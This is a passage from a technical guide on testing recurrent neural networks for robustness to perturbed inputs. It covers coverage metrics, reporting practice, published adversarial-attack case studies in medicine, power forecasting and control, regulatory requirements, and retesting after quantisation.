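- Sequence coverage converts the internal values over time into a string of symbols and counts how many of the possible strings occur.

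The last measure depends heavily on its settings. With three symbols, there are 243 possible strings of length 5 but about 3.5 billion of length 20, so 1,000 tests could cover only a tiny share of the longer strings.

According to Golshanrad and Faghih's *DeepCover* (2024), DeepStellar compresses the hidden states into fewer dimensions, divides the resulting space into a grid and treats each grid cell as one state. It then measures how many of the states and transitions from the training data also occur in the tests. Its other criteria give more weight to rare states and transitions or count visits to states that never occurred in training. *DeepCruiser* (2018), which builds a similar model, recommends measuring both states and transitions, since only transitions show how the network behaves over time.

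Coverage percentages aren't comparable between networks. When Golshanrad and Faghih applied DeepStellar's grid to networks trained on spoken commands, it produced 187,660 states for an LSTM and 14 for a GRU, so full coverage would be much easier to reach for the GRU.

They also tested whether the criteria relate to errors. They generated 1,000 suites of 1,000 inputs each by rotating and zooming digits or by changing the speed, pitch and noise of recordings. For each criterion, they compared the network's accuracy on whole suites with its accuracy on the inputs that reached the covered area. For basic state coverage, the difference was statistically significant in only 1 of 6 combinations of network and state-extraction method on digits, but in all 4 on speech. For basic transition coverage, it was significant in all 10.

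These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The covered inputs are a subset of each suite, and accuracy varies more in smaller samples. If a network is 95% accurate, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 inputs and 2.2 points for 100. The statistical test that Golshanrad and Faghih used compares entire distributions, so even a random subset of 100 inputs could produce a significant difference. A difference in accuracy also doesn't show that suites with higher coverage find more faults.

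Simple neuron coverage performed badly on the recurrent model tested in *RNN-Test* (2019). It reached 100% with at most four inputs, and tests guided by it found no adversarial inputs. Studies of other deep networks reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reviews this work and reports that raising coverage through retraining didn't necessarily make models more robust. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) identifies flaws in the design of the experiments that supported a newer criterion.

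Coverage-guided tests may still find faults that other methods miss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found them less effective than gradient-based tests overall, but retraining on gradient-based examples didn't repair the faults that the coverage-guided tests had uncovered. An evaluator can therefore use a list of unvisited transitions to design more tests, but shouldn't present the coverage percentage as a robustness score. To judge whether coverage guidance helps, the evaluator can compare how many distinct failures it and random testing find with the same number of network runs.

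### Reporting checklist

A reader needs the following details to interpret a result or repeat the evaluation:

- **Perturbation set.** Give the norm, the radius and its units, which frames can change, and whether the limit applies to each frame or to the whole sequence. State whether the changes affect the raw signal or processed features.
- **Sample selection.** Say how many inputs the test used, how the evaluator chose them and whether misclassified inputs count. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* uses the first 50 samples of each dataset and acknowledges that they may not be representative. Lin and colleagues skip misclassified images but don't say whether they replace them.
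- **Seeds.** Repeat the evaluation on several trained networks and report the spread as well as the average. Record the seeds for the attack and the verifier too. In the abstraction-refinement method, random background samples influence which neurons the verifier splits, so a different seed can change which proofs succeed.
- **Intervals.** Give a confidence interval for every percentage. For example, 35 successes out of 50 give a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. Publish the result for each input so that readers can compare models on the same inputs.
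- **Time budget.** Give the hardware, the time limit per input, and the number of attack steps, restarts and splits. Lin and colleagues' average times for spoken commands with 16 regions range from 458 to 682, so if these are in seconds, the 120-second limit for images can't have applied to the speech tests.
- **Unknown outcomes.** Report four counts: misclassified, broken by the attack, proven safe and unknown. Timeouts and crashes belong with the unknowns unless the attack found a failure. For the five sequences at a radius of 0.05, the counts are 1, 1, 2 and 1.

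## Decide what the results justify in deployment

A test may show that an LSTM's output stays the same when every reading changes by 2%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, how often readings change by more than 2%, and how the system responds to those larger changes. The evaluator should settle these points before running the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick a threshold that the network happens to meet.

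### From a test result to a decision

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) applies several of the steps to a network at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The network uses readings from two beam-loss sensors, taken while a crystal rotates, to detect when the crystal is at the right angle to steer stray particles into an absorber. The network is convolutional, but the steps are the same for a recurrent one.

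The deployment decision starts with the harm each error can cause. If the network signals alignment too early, operators may stop at a poor angle, where the crystal protects the machine less well. If it misses the right angle, they have to repeat the scan. The first error is worse, so the two need separate limits.

The perturbation set should come from operating data. Fink and colleagues separate electronic noise, which affects each sensor independently, from beam fluctuations, which affect both sensors together. Using signals from normal operation, they allow a shared change of up to 10% of each signal's standard deviation and an independent change of up to 2%.

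The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm each failure does and how many predictions the network makes. If a hospital's monitor makes 500,000 predictions a year and the hospital will tolerate five missed alarms from sensor noise in that time, the failure rate must be no higher than 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule for random trials, showing this takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. If the hospital can't show this, it needs a certificate, a second safeguard or a less ambitious use for the network.

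The test also has to include the preprocessing. CERN's software rescales each window of readings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fills short windows with zeros. A standard attack on the rescaled windows did not follow either rule and left 9.5% of 296 test windows unbroken. An attack that went through the real preprocessing but let the two sensors' readings change independently left 66.9% unbroken. Adding the shared and independent limits raised the figure to 79.4%.

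Ignoring the preprocessing can also hide real failures. Fink and colleagues used a second software library to run an attack that could alter the added zeros, and it left 71.6% of windows unbroken. The figure rose to 91.9% when they discarded the changes that failed in the real pipeline. An attack designed for the pipeline lowered it to 83.8%, so the first attack had missed real failures while searching among impossible ones.

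The last step is to choose a fallback for inputs outside the tested range, such as a human decision, a simpler model or a safe default action. Waiting for several predictions in a row to agree is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Fink and colleagues built a single perturbation that made the network give wrong predictions for consecutive overlapping windows in one scan, and those predictions agreed.

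### Prediction from medical records

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked an LSTM that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. They used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. Each record had 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours, and 11% of the patients had died.

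The attack lowers the score of the predicted outcome relative to the other outcome, while an l_1 penalty on the change keeps most entries exactly as they were. It turned a correct prediction of survival into one of death for more than half of the patients. It changed about 3% of the entries (27 of 912), none by more than 0.15 on variables scaled to between 0 and 1. Turning a correct prediction of death into one of survival was harder, but that error is more dangerous, so a hospital should ask for the results for each direction separately.

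It is less clear that ordinary measurement errors could do the same. A change of 0.15 is 15% of a variable's range, and Sun and colleagues don't compare it with the accuracy of laboratory measurements. They also attack the table after preprocessing, which fills a missing entry with the patient's average for that variable. An error in one real measurement would therefore shift every entry filled from that average, whereas the attack can change a single entry. The preprocessing also replaces outliers, which would remove some large errors. A more realistic test would add errors to the raw record and then preprocess it.

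Sun and colleagues use the attack to tell clinicians which measurements need extra care. They score each variable at each hour by multiplying the largest change the attack made there by the share of patients for whom it made one. Sodium and carbon dioxide scored highest when the attack changed the prediction from survival to death. But the score rises with the size of the change, so an entry where tiny errors flip many predictions can score lower than one where the attack needed large errors. Dividing the share of patients by the size of the change would better show where small errors matter.

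Researchers have since tried to keep the changes medically plausible. *SurvAttack* (2024), which attacks models that predict patient survival, scores each possible edit by its clinical similarity to the original and its effect on the prediction.

A mortality model can also fail by not reacting to critical vital signs. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, took records of healthy-looking patients from MIMIC-III and moved one or more vital signs into a critical range. When only one vital sign changed, an LSTM recognised 37.8% of the cases. A second LSTM, which first processes each variable separately, recognised 22.4%. For a body temperature below 34 °C, the second LSTM predicted a risk of death of at most 0.08, below its alarm threshold of 0.22. The first LSTM didn't react to low blood oxygen.

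These percentages aren't rates of missed deaths. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 generated cases, and the rest count as deaths because their values stay in a critical range. Some real patients with one critical value and otherwise healthy readings would survive. Still, a network that ignores blood oxygen would pass any test that only checks whether its answer stays the same when blood oxygen changes. An evaluation for medical use therefore also needs changes that the network must respond to.

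A model's errors on unperturbed inputs also matter. Sun and colleagues' LSTM missed about 19% of the patients who died, and about 59% of its predictions of death were wrong. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed deaths but increases false alarms. In *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation*, taking the highest risk from five LSTMs raised the share of deaths detected to above 90%, but nine patients who died still went undetected, and the ratio of false to true alerts rose to about 3 to 1. A hospital that already accepts this many false alerts may be unable to tolerate many more from sensor noise.

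### Electricity load forecasting

Grid operators forecast demand to decide which power stations to run. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) studied forecasting models, including a vanilla RNN and an LSTM, that use past demand, the time and the temperature. The temperatures often come from an outside weather service, so an attacker could alter them without access to the operator's own systems.

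The attacker tries to push the forecast up or down while changing each temperature by no more than a set amount. Chen and colleagues consider two ways to do this without knowing the forecaster's weights. The attacker can train a substitute forecaster on similar data and attack that, or query the real forecaster with slightly different temperatures and estimate the gradient from its outputs.

A companion study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), reports results for an RNN that forecasts Swiss electricity demand. Temperature changes of up to 1 °F (about 0.6 °C) moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some hours, and changes of up to 5 °F moved it by more than 1,200. The query-based attack did about as well as one that used the model's weights. Comparing two weather services would do little to stop the attack if the check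 tolerates a difference of 2 °C, since much smaller changes are enough.

Random errors look far less serious. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) added Gaussian noise to the temperature inputs of a state-space model that forecasts electricity demand in California. With a standard deviation of 2 °C, which the paper calls typical of day-ahead weather forecasts, accuracy fell by less than 10%. The model was still competitive with models that don't use weather data, so one that doesn't use them would be a reasonable fallback when the weather data look suspicious.

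The two results don't contradict each other, because one gives the largest shifts in megawatts for one model and the other gives an average error for a different model on a different grid. The noise test may also be too easy if its errors are independent from hour to hour, since a real forecast can be too warm all day. The operator should also test temperature offsets that last for a day or more.

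The choice of attack also affects this evidence. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) compared PGD with an attack that changes only the ten weather inputs with the largest gradients. Under the same limit and number of steps, the ten-input attack raised an LSTM's squared error 2.41 times as much as PGD did, on average. The paper concludes that the weakness lies in a few inputs. But PGD could have made only the same ten changes, so its poorer result also shows that it missed the worst case by a wide margin. An operator who relied on PGD alone would have set the reserve too low.

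For a model that forecasts electricity demand, the acceptance threshold can be in megawatts. If an operator holds 600 megawatts in reserve against forecast errors, a perturbation that shifts the forecast by 500 megawatts leaves only 100 for all other errors. The limit should be stricter for forecasts that are too low, because those can cause power cuts, while forecasts that are too high mainly waste money.

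### Recurrent models in feedback control

In a feedback loop, an error in one prediction changes the next input. Suppose the true state of a plant follows x_(t+1) = 1.2 x_t + u_t, where u_t is the command from a recurrent controller that responds to small readings roughly as −0.7 times the reading. If the sensor reads too high by d, then

    x_(t+1) = 1.2 x_t − 0.7 (x_t + d) = 0.5 x_t − 0.7 d

and the plant settles at −1.4d. A test on recorded data would show that an offset of 0.1 changes the command by 0.07. In the loop, the same offset moves the plant by 0.14.

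Low sensitivity can be dangerous here, as it was with blood oxygen. If an unusual reading saturates the controller and its response weakens from −0.7 to −0.1, any deviation is multiplied by 1.1 at each step instead of 0.5, so it grows by 10% per step. The controller looks more robust on recorded data because its command barely changes, but it no longer stabilises the plant.

A conventional controller can also use a recurrent network as its model of the system it controls. In model predictive control, the controller predicts the results of possible sequences of commands over the next several steps. It applies the first command of the best sequence, takes a new measurement and plans again. Bonassi and colleagues illustrate such a model with a simulated chemical plant that has two reactors and a separator. They use three ten-unit LSTMs, one for each vessel, and each LSTM receives the predictions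 for the vessels that feed its own.

Because the plant recycles some material from the separator to the first reactor, errors can circulate through the three networks. If each network amplifies an error in its input by 10%, all three look harmless when tested separately, but the error grows by about a third on every circuit (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). The evaluator should therefore test the networks together, with their predictions feeding into each other as they do in use.

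The stability bound from the section on sequences of any length can enter the controller's safety margin. Bonassi and colleagues describe the real output as the model's output plus an unknown error from a bounded set. If the controller keeps the predicted output far enough inside the permitted range, the real output stays within the range for every error in that set. An error in the model's inputs adds a further term. For a contracting model,

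    margin = largest model error + κ ε / (1 − λ)

when the output is one component of the state. Suppose the level in a tank has to stay between 0 and 2 metres, the model error is at most 0.1 metres, κ = 1, and a faulty flow meter can be off by 0.03 in the model's units. With λ = 0.5, the margin is 0.16 metres, and the controller has to keep the predicted level between 0.16 and 1.84. With λ = 0.9, the margin is 0.4. With λ = 0.99, it is 3.1 metres, more than the height of the range, so no plan satisfies the constraint. If the engineers estimated the model error from logs that already contain the meter's faults, adding both terms counts some of the error twice.

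Bonassi and colleagues warn that the approach becomes impractical if the bound on the model error is too loose. The error also affects the observer, the part of the controller that estimates the model's hidden state from measurements, and can invalidate the proof that this estimate converges.

Their experiment tests how well the LSTMs fit the plant, not how they respond to perturbed inputs. On a single test sequence of 1,000 steps, the three linked LSTMs scored 82.7% on a measure of fit, against 62.5% for a single LSTM model with the same number of units. The fit was worst for the vessel temperatures, at 68% to 70%. An average fit doesn't measure the largest error, which is needed to set the margin. The case here for using stability bounds in control therefore rests on mathematics, not on a measured reduction in failures.

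### What a local result leaves open

A certificate covers the region around one tested input. If a verifier certifies 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen records, about 90% (±2 percentage points) of new records from the same source should also be certifiable, but you can't tell from this result which ones.

It also assumes that new records resemble the old ones. The patients in MIMIC-III were admitted to one hospital between 2001 and 2012, so a hospital with different patients, equipment or test-ordering habits needs its own sample. An electricity demand forecaster also needs a new sample after many households have installed heat pumps, because demand then responds differently to cold weather.

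Faults outside the perturbation set remain untested. For example, a certificate of robustness to small errors in every laboratory value doesn't cover a missing or delayed result, or one that belongs to another patient.

Finally, a stable prediction can be wrong. Levene and Harris point out that measuring robustness makes little sense when a model performs badly without noise. Some robustness metrics can hide wrong predictions. For example, Fink and colleagues' formula counts a window as robust if the attack can't change the prediction, even if it was wrong, so the robustness score can be higher than accuracy under attack.

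### Do worst-case tests overstate the risk?

The argument against worst-case tests is that natural errors aren't chosen to do the most damage. For example, independent random errors of up to 0.3 rarely change the small network's answer, although an attack of that size succeeds. A company that rejects a network because it fails a worst-case test may keep an older method that makes more mistakes in everyday use.

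That objection is fair when nobody can tamper with the inputs and a single failure does little harm. It is weaker when there are many inputs. A monitor that makes hourly predictions for 1,000 patients makes 8.76 million a year, so a failure rate of one in a million still means about nine failures a year. The objection is also weaker for lasting faults, such as a constant sensor offset, which can do nearly as much damage as an attack.

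Even rare failures matter when the network faces an attacker. Suppose one random change in a million fools the network. An attacker with a copy of it can try a million random changes offline, with a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and then use that change repeatedly.

A realistic perturbation set removes much of the disagreement. At CERN, most of the apparent failures disappeared when the test kept the sensors' shared movements and the real preprocessing, even though the search was still worst-case. If a network passes such a test, there is no need to argue about how often failures would occur. If it fails, the evaluator should find out who or what could cause the failing change. When an outsider can write to that input, as with the weather data, the failure should count in full. When only natural faults can cause it, the evaluator can estimate how often it would happen by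 running random tests with correlated and lasting faults.

### What the rules ask

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and developers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples).

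The article sets no numerical threshold, radius or test method. Under it, developers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 9 also requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Developers must therefore choose the numbers themselves and defend their choice.

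These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Whether a particular forecaster or mortality model counts as high-risk depends on its intended use. The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but a forecast used only for buying power may fall outside it.

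ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which include certification. Neither part sets a pass mark. A company can follow the standard and still choose a perturbation radius too small to matter, so any company that claims conformity should also report the perturbation set and threshold it used.

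### Check inputs while the system runs

A deployed system should check whether each input lies within the conditions the evaluator tested. The simplest check compares every reading with a minimum and a maximum. Others limit how fast a reading can change, how long it can stay exactly constant and how many frames can be missing. In a recurrent network, a bad frame that enters the hidden state can affect later outputs, so replacing the output for one step isn't enough. The system should either keep the frame out of the state or restart the network from a clean stretch of data.

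Range checks miss two kinds of failure found in recurrent models. Pias and colleagues kept their altered vital signs between the lowest and highest values in the data, so a check based on those limits would have passed all of them. An adversary can also stay below the alarm threshold, as Anand and Pappas did with a scaling attack on a state-space forecaster.

The system can also check the margin of each prediction. For the small network, errors of up to ε per frame move the final state by less than 2ε, whatever the sequence length. If the sensor's tolerance is 0.1, any answer based on a final state within 0.2 of zero could be the result of sensor error, and the system can send it to a person. The original input, with a final state of 0.371, would pass. The check takes one comparison per prediction and covers untested inputs, but it can't detect a wrong answer whose final state is far from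 zero.

The evaluator should count how often the checks flag ordinary data. If they send 5% of 500,000 predictions a year to clinicians, that is about 68 a day, and the clinicians may start to approve them without looking.

### Retest after retraining or quantisation

A certificate applies only to the weights it was computed for. Retraining replaces those weights, and quantisation rounds them so that they take fewer bits, which saves memory and time. Either can change robustness without noticeably changing test accuracy. When Lim and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without noise on ordered digits, clean accuracy barely differed but accuracy under strong noise differed greatly, so a team that checked only clean accuracy after retraining would have missed the difference.

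A model's weak points can also change when it is retrained. Sun and colleagues trained their LSTM on five different splits of the data and reported how much each variable's susceptibility score varied. For changes from death to survival, carbon dioxide had an average score of 0.43 with a spread of 0.39, while creatinine had an average of 1.95 with a spread of 0.46. Creatinine was clearly a weak point throughout, but a list of variables to watch that includes carbon dioxide may be wrong after the next retraining. Part of the variation comes from testing different patients in each split.

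Small rounding errors can invalidate a tight certificate. Suppose quantisation changes the small network's recurrent weight from 0.5 to 0.47. The radius at which the answer flips then falls from 0.266 to 0.264, so a certificate for radius 0.265 that was valid for the original network would be false for the rounded one.

In a contracting network, the evaluator can allow for the rounding error instead of repeating the proof. Rounding here changes the state by at most 0.03 per step, so the total error is at most 0.03/(1 − 0.5) = 0.06 for a sequence of any length. Subtracting 0.06 from the final state of 0.371 lowers the length-independent certified radius from about 0.185 to 0.155.

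Quantisation can reduce robustness much more in networks with a long memory. With a recurrent weight of 1.1 and no input, the one-unit network holds its state near 0.503, and a single input must be below −0.55 to flip the sign. If quantisation rounds the weight to 1.0, the state decays to about 0.12 after 100 steps, and an input of about −0.12 can flip it. After ten steps, the state is still about 0.31, so a retest on short sequences would miss most of the damage.

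The retest should therefore use the exact version of the network that will be deployed and sequences as long as those it will process. It can begin with stored inputs that broke earlier versions, which takes minutes and may be enough to reject the new version. If the new version passes, the evaluator still has to run the full attack again, because the stored inputs came from a search on different weights.
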